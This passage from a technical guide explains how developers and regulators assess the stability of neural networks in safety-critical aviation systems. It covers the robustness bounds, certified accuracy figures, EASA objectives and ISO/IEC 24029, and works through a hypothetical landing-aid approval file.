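The main assumption, isoperimetry, is that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that one given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of these to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

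MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d). With 60,000 parameters, the bound on L is √784 = 28, and lowering it to 1 takes 47 million parameters. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. They call these estimates highly speculative.

The theorem also assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size, and a model that fits the noise. It therefore does not apply if a developer stops training before that point, and Bubeck and Sellke connect this with Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping. Later work has varied the assumptions. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves the same bound for inputs with more extreme values, if there are enough training examples for the size of the model. *Does Order Matter* (2026)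 mentions an extension to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that, without isoperimetry, about n parameters may be enough.

A large model is not necessarily smooth. Peter cites a type of network that stays unstable however large it gets. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that a small model can be both smooth and closely fitted to noisy data, but it does not show whether a particular large model is stable.

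### Current scores

Hu and colleagues' results show how much accuracy certified stability costs today. The certified distances are Euclidean.

| Images | Parameters | Certified distance | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
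| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows describe separate networks, each trained for its own distance. Training for the larger distance lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. Even the more accurate of the two is far less accurate than the ordinary network that Zheng and colleagues used in 2016, which reached 77.8%. The distances are also small. A distance of 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level.

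Among classifiers without certificates, the best result on CIFAR-10 is still the 74% accuracy under attack that Bartoldson and colleagues reached. According to Brau and colleagues, that classifier trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues project that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

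Developers of image classifiers can expect adversarial training to reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, except on easy tasks like MNIST. The loss has shrunk as models and training sets have grown. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training even improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples.

### Narrowing the conditions of use

If retraining does not help enough, developers can restrict the conditions in which the model operates. Suppose 80 of the landing aid's 1,000 test images show dawn, and those 80 include 25 of the 60 failures. Excluding dawn from the operational design domain leaves 35 failures in 920 images, which lowers the failure rate from 6% to 3.8%.

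The restriction works only if something enforces it. A clock-based rule would still let the aid operate at midday under a storm cloud that makes the scene as dark as dawn. A light sensor would catch that case but might miss low sun reflecting off a wet runway. Pilots may also need the aid most in the conditions the developers excluded.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input monitor checks each input and rejects those that look too different from the training data. It can measure the distance to the nearest training example, usually in a learned representation, or check how the model behaves around the input. *SmOOD* (2022) takes the second approach, testing whether the local sensitivity of networks used in aircraft design can reveal unfamiliar inputs.

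Both kinds of monitor can miss the inputs that matter. A learned representation does not always separate familiar images from very different ones. A sensitivity monitor accepts an unfamiliar input if the model's output changes little around it, so it would accept every image given to the runway detector that always outputs "clear". Neither kind can detect concept shift.

False alarms are the other problem. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar frames raises 1,080 false alarms an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row before raising an alarm reduces that number but delays the response to a real problem.

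### Combining answers over time

A system that processes video can take a majority vote over recent frames. If a detector errs on 1% of frames and the errors are independent, a vote over five frames is wrong about once in 100,000 votes. But errors on adjacent frames are rarely independent. A smear on the lens, for example, can cause the same error in all five.

Voting can also turn a flickering output into one that is steadily wrong. Suppose a detector has an independent 40% chance of recognising an obstacle in each frame, and otherwise outputs "clear". Its answer changes between 48% of adjacent frames, an obvious warning. A majority vote over five frames is right only 32% of the time, and over 25 frames only 15%. The output flickers much less, so a test that measured only the flip rate would show an improvement. Developers should therefore record the individual answers as well as the combined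 one, and measure how long wrong answers last.

A majority vote over recent frames also delays correct changes. In a five-frame vote, a new answer needs three frames to win, which takes 0.1 seconds at 30 frames per second. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 7 m in that time. With a 25-frame vote, the delay grows to 0.43 seconds, and the aircraft covers 30 m.

### Handing over to a simpler system or a person

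When the monitor rejects an input or the answers disagree, the system can hand control to a fallback. This could be a person or a simpler program with well-understood behaviour, such as one that breaks off the landing.

A fallback helps little if the same fault affects it. A simpler program that uses the same camera receives images with the same smear. A person who serves as the fallback may be distracted, as the operator was in the Tempe crash, or may not have time to understand the situation. If a pilot needs five seconds to take over, the aircraft travels 350 m in that time. People also tend to pay less attention to a system when they seldom have to intervene.

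The opposite problem is handing over too often. A cautious rule would reject every prediction that lacks a certificate. On the more thoroughly trained of the two Airbus networks, CROWN could not certify 471 of 1,000 test points, so this rule would send almost half the cases to the fallback. Developers have to test a fallback used that often as thoroughly as the model.

### Repeating the tests

Every remedy makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

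| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All of them, including accuracy, minimal pairs and certificates | None of the old model's results |
| Correcting the requirement | Stability at every test point | Accuracy, and any certificate that covers the new neighbourhood and tolerance |
| Narrowing the domain | Accuracy and failure rates on the remaining conditions, and the check that enforces the limit | Certificates for test points still in the domain |
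| Adding an input monitor | Missed detections, false alarms, and the model's errors on accepted inputs | The model's certificates |
| Combining answers | Accuracy, delay and length of errors for the combined output | Certificates for single frames |
| Adding a fallback | The fallback's own performance and the handover, including its timing | The model's own results |

Retraining needs more new evidence than any other fix, even if the developers changed only a few labels, as the earlier comparison of networks trained with different random seeds showed.

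The retrained model also needs new test points. Once the developers have used the 60 failures to decide what data to collect, the original 1,000 images no longer show how the model performs on unseen inputs. Repeatedly retraining and checking against one test set also makes it less reliable, though more slowly. If 20 retrained models all have a true failure rate of 5% and their results vary independently, the best will typically show a rate of about 3.7% on 1,000 independent test points. The developers should therefore reserve some flights at the start and use them only to test the model they intend to release.

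## Judging whether the evidence is enough for safety-critical use

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify using the model where an error could hurt people. The main official texts call for developers to set their own stability limits, justify them and show that the model meets them. They do not name a flip rate or a share of certified test points that makes a model stable enough, so a reviewer has to judge the limits as well as the results.

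### EASA's objectives for stability

The most detailed requirements come from aviation. In March 2024, the European regulator EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which lists numbered objectives for companies seeking approval. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can refer to it in a particular certification project.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
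|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example when training examples or the random starting parameters change |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability under expected fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions, including snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs |
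| LM-16 | Confirm that the checks on the trained model are complete |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Check stability and robustness again on the inference model, which is the version that runs on the target hardware |

Tests on one trained model can satisfy LM-12, but for LM-11 the developers have to retrain the model several times and compare the results.

EASA lets the applicant set the acceptable level of each measure, but expects the size of the perturbations to be representative of the domain. It does not accept systems that keep learning in operation. A company that buys a ready-to-run model is exempt from LM-12 but still has to meet IMP-09, so it has to test stability even though someone else trained the model.

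### Covering the whole domain

LM-12 applies to the whole domain, but a certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one test point. EASA acknowledges that formal methods appear to be limited to local evaluations. Applicants therefore have to argue that results from a finite set of test points hold across the whole domain.

LM-16 includes a check that the performance tests cover all pairs of domain parameters. Suppose the landing aid's domain has eight parameters, such as time of day, visibility and runway surface, each divided into four ranges. The 28 pairs of parameters have 16 combinations each, which makes 448 combinations to cover. Covering every combination of all eight parameters would take at least 65,536 test points. Testing all pairs takes far fewer, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as dawn, haze and a wet runway.

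Choosing test points at random from real landings can miss it too. If those three conditions occur independently on 5%, 4% and 10% of landings, they coincide on one landing in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 landings then has an 82% chance of containing no such case.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls these two aims completeness (the data include all the combinations) and representativeness (the data follow the distribution in use). It reports that the literature still lacks a process that satisfies EASA's requirements for both. In the meantime, developers can test rare conditions more often than they occur in use, then weight the results by how common each condition is.

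For models with few inputs, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes running the model at every point of a grid that spans the domain, and treats this as covering all stability cases. With five inputs and 50 values for each, that takes about 313 million runs, which is feasible for a small network. A grid can still miss a narrow spike between two of its points, like the one at 1.05 in the earlier example. The system can avoid untested inputs by rounding them to the grid. Alternatively, the developers can limit the size of any missed spike by proving an upper bound L on the model's Lipschitz constant. With one input and a grid spacing of h, the output can differ from its value at the nearest grid point by at most L × h/2, which is 0.07 if L is 14 and h is 0.01.

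The domain itself may be hard to write down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition i gives any new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the scores as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

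and count x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two recorded conditions with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This makes the limits of the domain explicit and repeatable. But a domain built from past flights leaves out conditions that nobody has recorded, and an aircraft may still meet them.

### Changes in progress in aviation

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

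EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may not be present during operation. A reviewer of a Level 3 system can rely less on a person to catch an unstable output.

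EASA describes Issue 03 as building on Issue 02, so the stability objectives will probably remain in some form. Until the final texts appear, applicants should say which issue they followed.

The industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

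### ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, such as the exact solvers described earlier. They can be used to check a yes-or-no requirement, such as whether the output stays within a limit, or to answer an open question, such as how large the stable region is.

According to Part 2, guarantees over all possible inputs are more realistic when each input has a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance, because developers can then state which values are valid.

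Part 3 covers statistical methods. The December 8, 2025 version is a draft that ISO/IEC circulated for comment and could change without notice, so a file that cites part 3 should include the version.

The two parts use "sensitivity" differently. In part 2 it means how much the output varies, so higher sensitivity usually means less stability. In the draft of part 3 it means the ability to keep the output within a certain neighbourhood, which is desirable. According to a note in part 2, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative, which contradicts that part's own definition. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease who test positive for it. A reviewer who reads "high sensitivity" in a medical file should therefore ask for the formula.

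The draft of part 3 generally requires testers to set their thresholds before the assessment, but developers who set no threshold at the start of the project can set one during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. Such a threshold may reflect what the current model achieves rather than what the rest of the system can tolerate.

The draft counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, so it can also pass a system whose true failure rate is above it. If the threshold is 1% and the tester runs 100 cases, a model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance of showing no failures and passing. A stricter rule would require the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate to be below the threshold. For a 1% threshold, that takes about 300 cases without a failure.

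Under the draft, a score like CLEVER is acceptable only for comparing models. If a file contains no other evidence, the reviewer can tell which of two models did better but not whether either is good enough.

### The AI Act and the road-vehicle standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no numerical limits. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their security measures must address adversarial examples where appropriate.

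For most aviation products, Article 15 applies only indirectly, through the rules that EASA is now drafting. In other fields, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

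A European standard is meant to fill in the details. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), expects prEN 18229-2 to become the basic standard for assessing accuracy and robustness under the Act. The standard was still under development in December 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle document published in 2024, centres on an assurance argument rather than a list of objectives like EASA's. In this argument, the developer links claims about the AI system to evidence and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. A car maker might therefore accept a detector whose detections come and go between frames if tests show that the tracking software compensates for the errors. EASA also ties its limits to a safety assessment of the whole system, but it asks for evidence about the stability of the model itself too.

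This kind of argument is only as strong as its evidence. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the road-vehicle document in a survey of standards and warns that testing may miss edge cases in poorly behaved models.

### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out which methods could meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes three aviation tasks:

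- **Speech recognition** for air traffic control, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise, fast speech and French or Chinese accents.
- **Visual inspection** of aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- **Collision avoidance** for drones with ACAS Xu, where a network has to reproduce the values in a set of lookup tables.

Before the experiments, the team judged how well each kind of method suited each purpose.

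| Purpose | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods |
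| Large models and domains | Needs people | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

Based on the experiments on the aviation tasks and on examples from space, cars and healthcare, the MLEAP Consortium concluded that EASA's stability and robustness requirements can be applied in practice, and that testers should combine methods. This conclusion is about the methods and does not mean that the three systems were stable enough to approve.

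Results for guarantees about average performance on unseen data were mixed. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. One bound that EASA quotes helps to explain this. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits the gap between the training error and the error in use to

√( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures the complexity of the family of models. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.09 if d is 1,000. If d is 100,000 it is 0.55, which is useless for a safety decision.

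The methods also worked better on some tasks than on others. Tests of whether the data were complete and representative gave results for tables and images but were not helpful when tried on speech. For collision avoidance, two techniques for handling unbalanced training data did not clearly improve results on unseen inputs, although the consortium thinks they might improve stability.

The MLEAP Consortium also asks what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the 5% of errors are distributed. The same question applies to nearly every percentage reported as evidence of stability.

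### An invented file

A hypothetical manufacturer seeks approval for a camera system that labels each frame of a landing approach "clear" or "obstacle" and warns the pilots of obstacles. Its application contains these results from 20 landings not used in training.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates at 1,000 test points, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel | 96% certified |
| 10,000 random perturbations of the same size, ten at each test point | No failures |
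| Adjacent frames in 108,000 frames of video | 2% flip rate |

The reviewer should first ask when the manufacturer set its limits and how it chose them. If 0.01 is the measured noise of this camera, the certificates are relevant to sensor noise. If the engineers chose 0.01 because larger values gave fewer certificates, the 96% is much weaker evidence.

**The certificates.** For 960 images, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can alter the label, provided the verification software is correct. The certificates do not show that the labels are right, and the other 40 images may have counterexamples or may only have been too hard for the tool. The reviewer should ask how many of the 40 have known counterexamples, and for separate results on each label. Suppose the manufacturer replies:

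| Correct label | Images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 950 | 940 (99%) |
| Obstacle | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The overall figure was high mainly because most images show an empty runway. Fewer than half of the images that matter most have a certificate.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. If the 1,000 images were independent, the margin of error on 96% would be about 1.2 percentage points. But there are 50 from each landing, and similar images tend to give similar results. With m images per landing and a correlation of ρ between their results, the sample is worth as much as

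1,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. If ρ is 0.1, that is about 170 images, and the margin grows to about 3 points. The manufacturer should add landings, especially landings with obstacles, instead of more frames from the same 20.

With no failures in 10,000 random draws, the average failure rate around these 1,000 images is probably below 0.03%. Only the 400 draws at the 40 uncertified points added evidence, because the other 9,600 were at certified points, where a failure was impossible. If the manufacturer had made all 10,000 draws at those 40 points and seen no failures, the average failure rate there would probably be below 0.03%. Since they are 4% of the total, the rate for the whole set would probably be below 0.0012%, a limit 25 times lower.

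The result is weaker for new images. Taking ten draws per image instead of one does not help the tester find an image on which every draw fails, because the tester must first pick that image. The upper limit on the failure rate across the domain therefore depends on the 1,000 images and is about 0.3%, even if the images are independent. At 30 frames a second, that would be 324 failures an hour. The reviewer should ask for a directed search at the 40 uncertified points and for random draws at new images with recorded camera noise.

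In the video, a 2% flip rate is about 2,160 label changes, or 108 per landing. Some may be correct, because an obstacle can come into view, but that would normally explain only one or two per landing. The result also shows that the other tests left out much of what happens in real video. A moving camera changes many pixels by more than 0.01 between frames, so the certificates probably cover very few pairs of real frames. The manufacturer should measure how many they cover.

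The flip rate does not show how often the system is wrong. A run of wrong frames causes one flip when it starts and another when it ends, so 2,160 flips could be 1,080 runs. If each run lasts one frame, 1% of frames are wrong, but if each lasts ten, 10% are wrong at the same flip rate. The reviewer needs correct labels for the video, the length of the wrong runs and separate results for frames with obstacles.

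The file has no evidence for LM-11. The manufacturer should retrain the model several times with different random seeds and slightly altered training data, then report how much the certified share and the flip rate vary. If the certified share ranges from 70% to 96%, the submitted model was probably the best of the batch, and the next update could be much less stable. For LM-13, the manufacturer should also add results in fog, snow and low sun.

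### Checks on the target hardware

All the results so far come from the trained model, not from the version in the aircraft. The draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 calls for assessing any change in arithmetic, including in the order of calculations. EASA asks applicants to show that conversion preserved the model's properties, and to assess differences between the computers used for training and verification. They can skip this comparison if they verify all the properties on the target hardware.

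Some certificates can still hold after conversion. Suppose the manufacturer proves that the conversion changes each of the two scores by at most 0.05 anywhere in the neighbourhoods. The gap between the scores can then shrink by at most 0.1. If the original proofs show a gap above 0.1 for 880 of the 960 certified images, those 880 certificates still hold, apart from the effect of any further rounding on the new hardware. The other 80 images need new proofs. The manufacturer can rerun the video on the aircraft's own computer, and this test also shows whether the computer processes every frame in time.

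### Checks during operation

Approval depends on conditions that may not last. The draft of part 3 requires operators to collect representative data regularly and test it against the original thresholds, more often when the risk is higher. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask how the operator will detect and manage declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

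The flip rate is convenient for this because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. If it varies between landings with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the average over 20 independent landings has a standard error of 0.22 points. A rise from 2% to 3% would be easy to see in a month with 20 landings. But a detector that has started to miss every obstacle may flip less than before, so people also have to label a sample of frames, including all known obstacles.

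The operator should decide in advance what to do if a limit is exceeded. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends a documented rule for which changes trigger a new evaluation. It also recommends updating the assurance case whenever developers retrain the model or when the data pipeline or operating conditions change. For the obstacle detector, the rule might require the operator to run new tests for any software update, camera replacement or new airport, and to suspend the warnings if the flip rate exceeds 3%.

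### The decision

The amount of evidence needed depends on how pilots would use the system. EASA says the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. If pilots would continue a landing because the display shows "clear", this file is far from sufficient, because most of the obstacle images have no certificate and nobody knows how long the system can miss an obstacle.

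If the system only adds warnings to the pilots' normal lookout, an obstacle it misses should leave them no worse off, as long as they do not start to rely on it. But 1,080 spells of wrong output in 20 landings is an average of 54 per landing. Since the runway is nearly always clear, most of these would be false alarms, and pilots would soon ignore the warnings.

A reasonable decision is to refuse approval for now but allow a trial in which the system records its output without showing it to the pilots. The trial could supply video from many more landings and test the actual hardware. Real obstacles are rare, so the manufacturer would also have to stage some on a closed runway.
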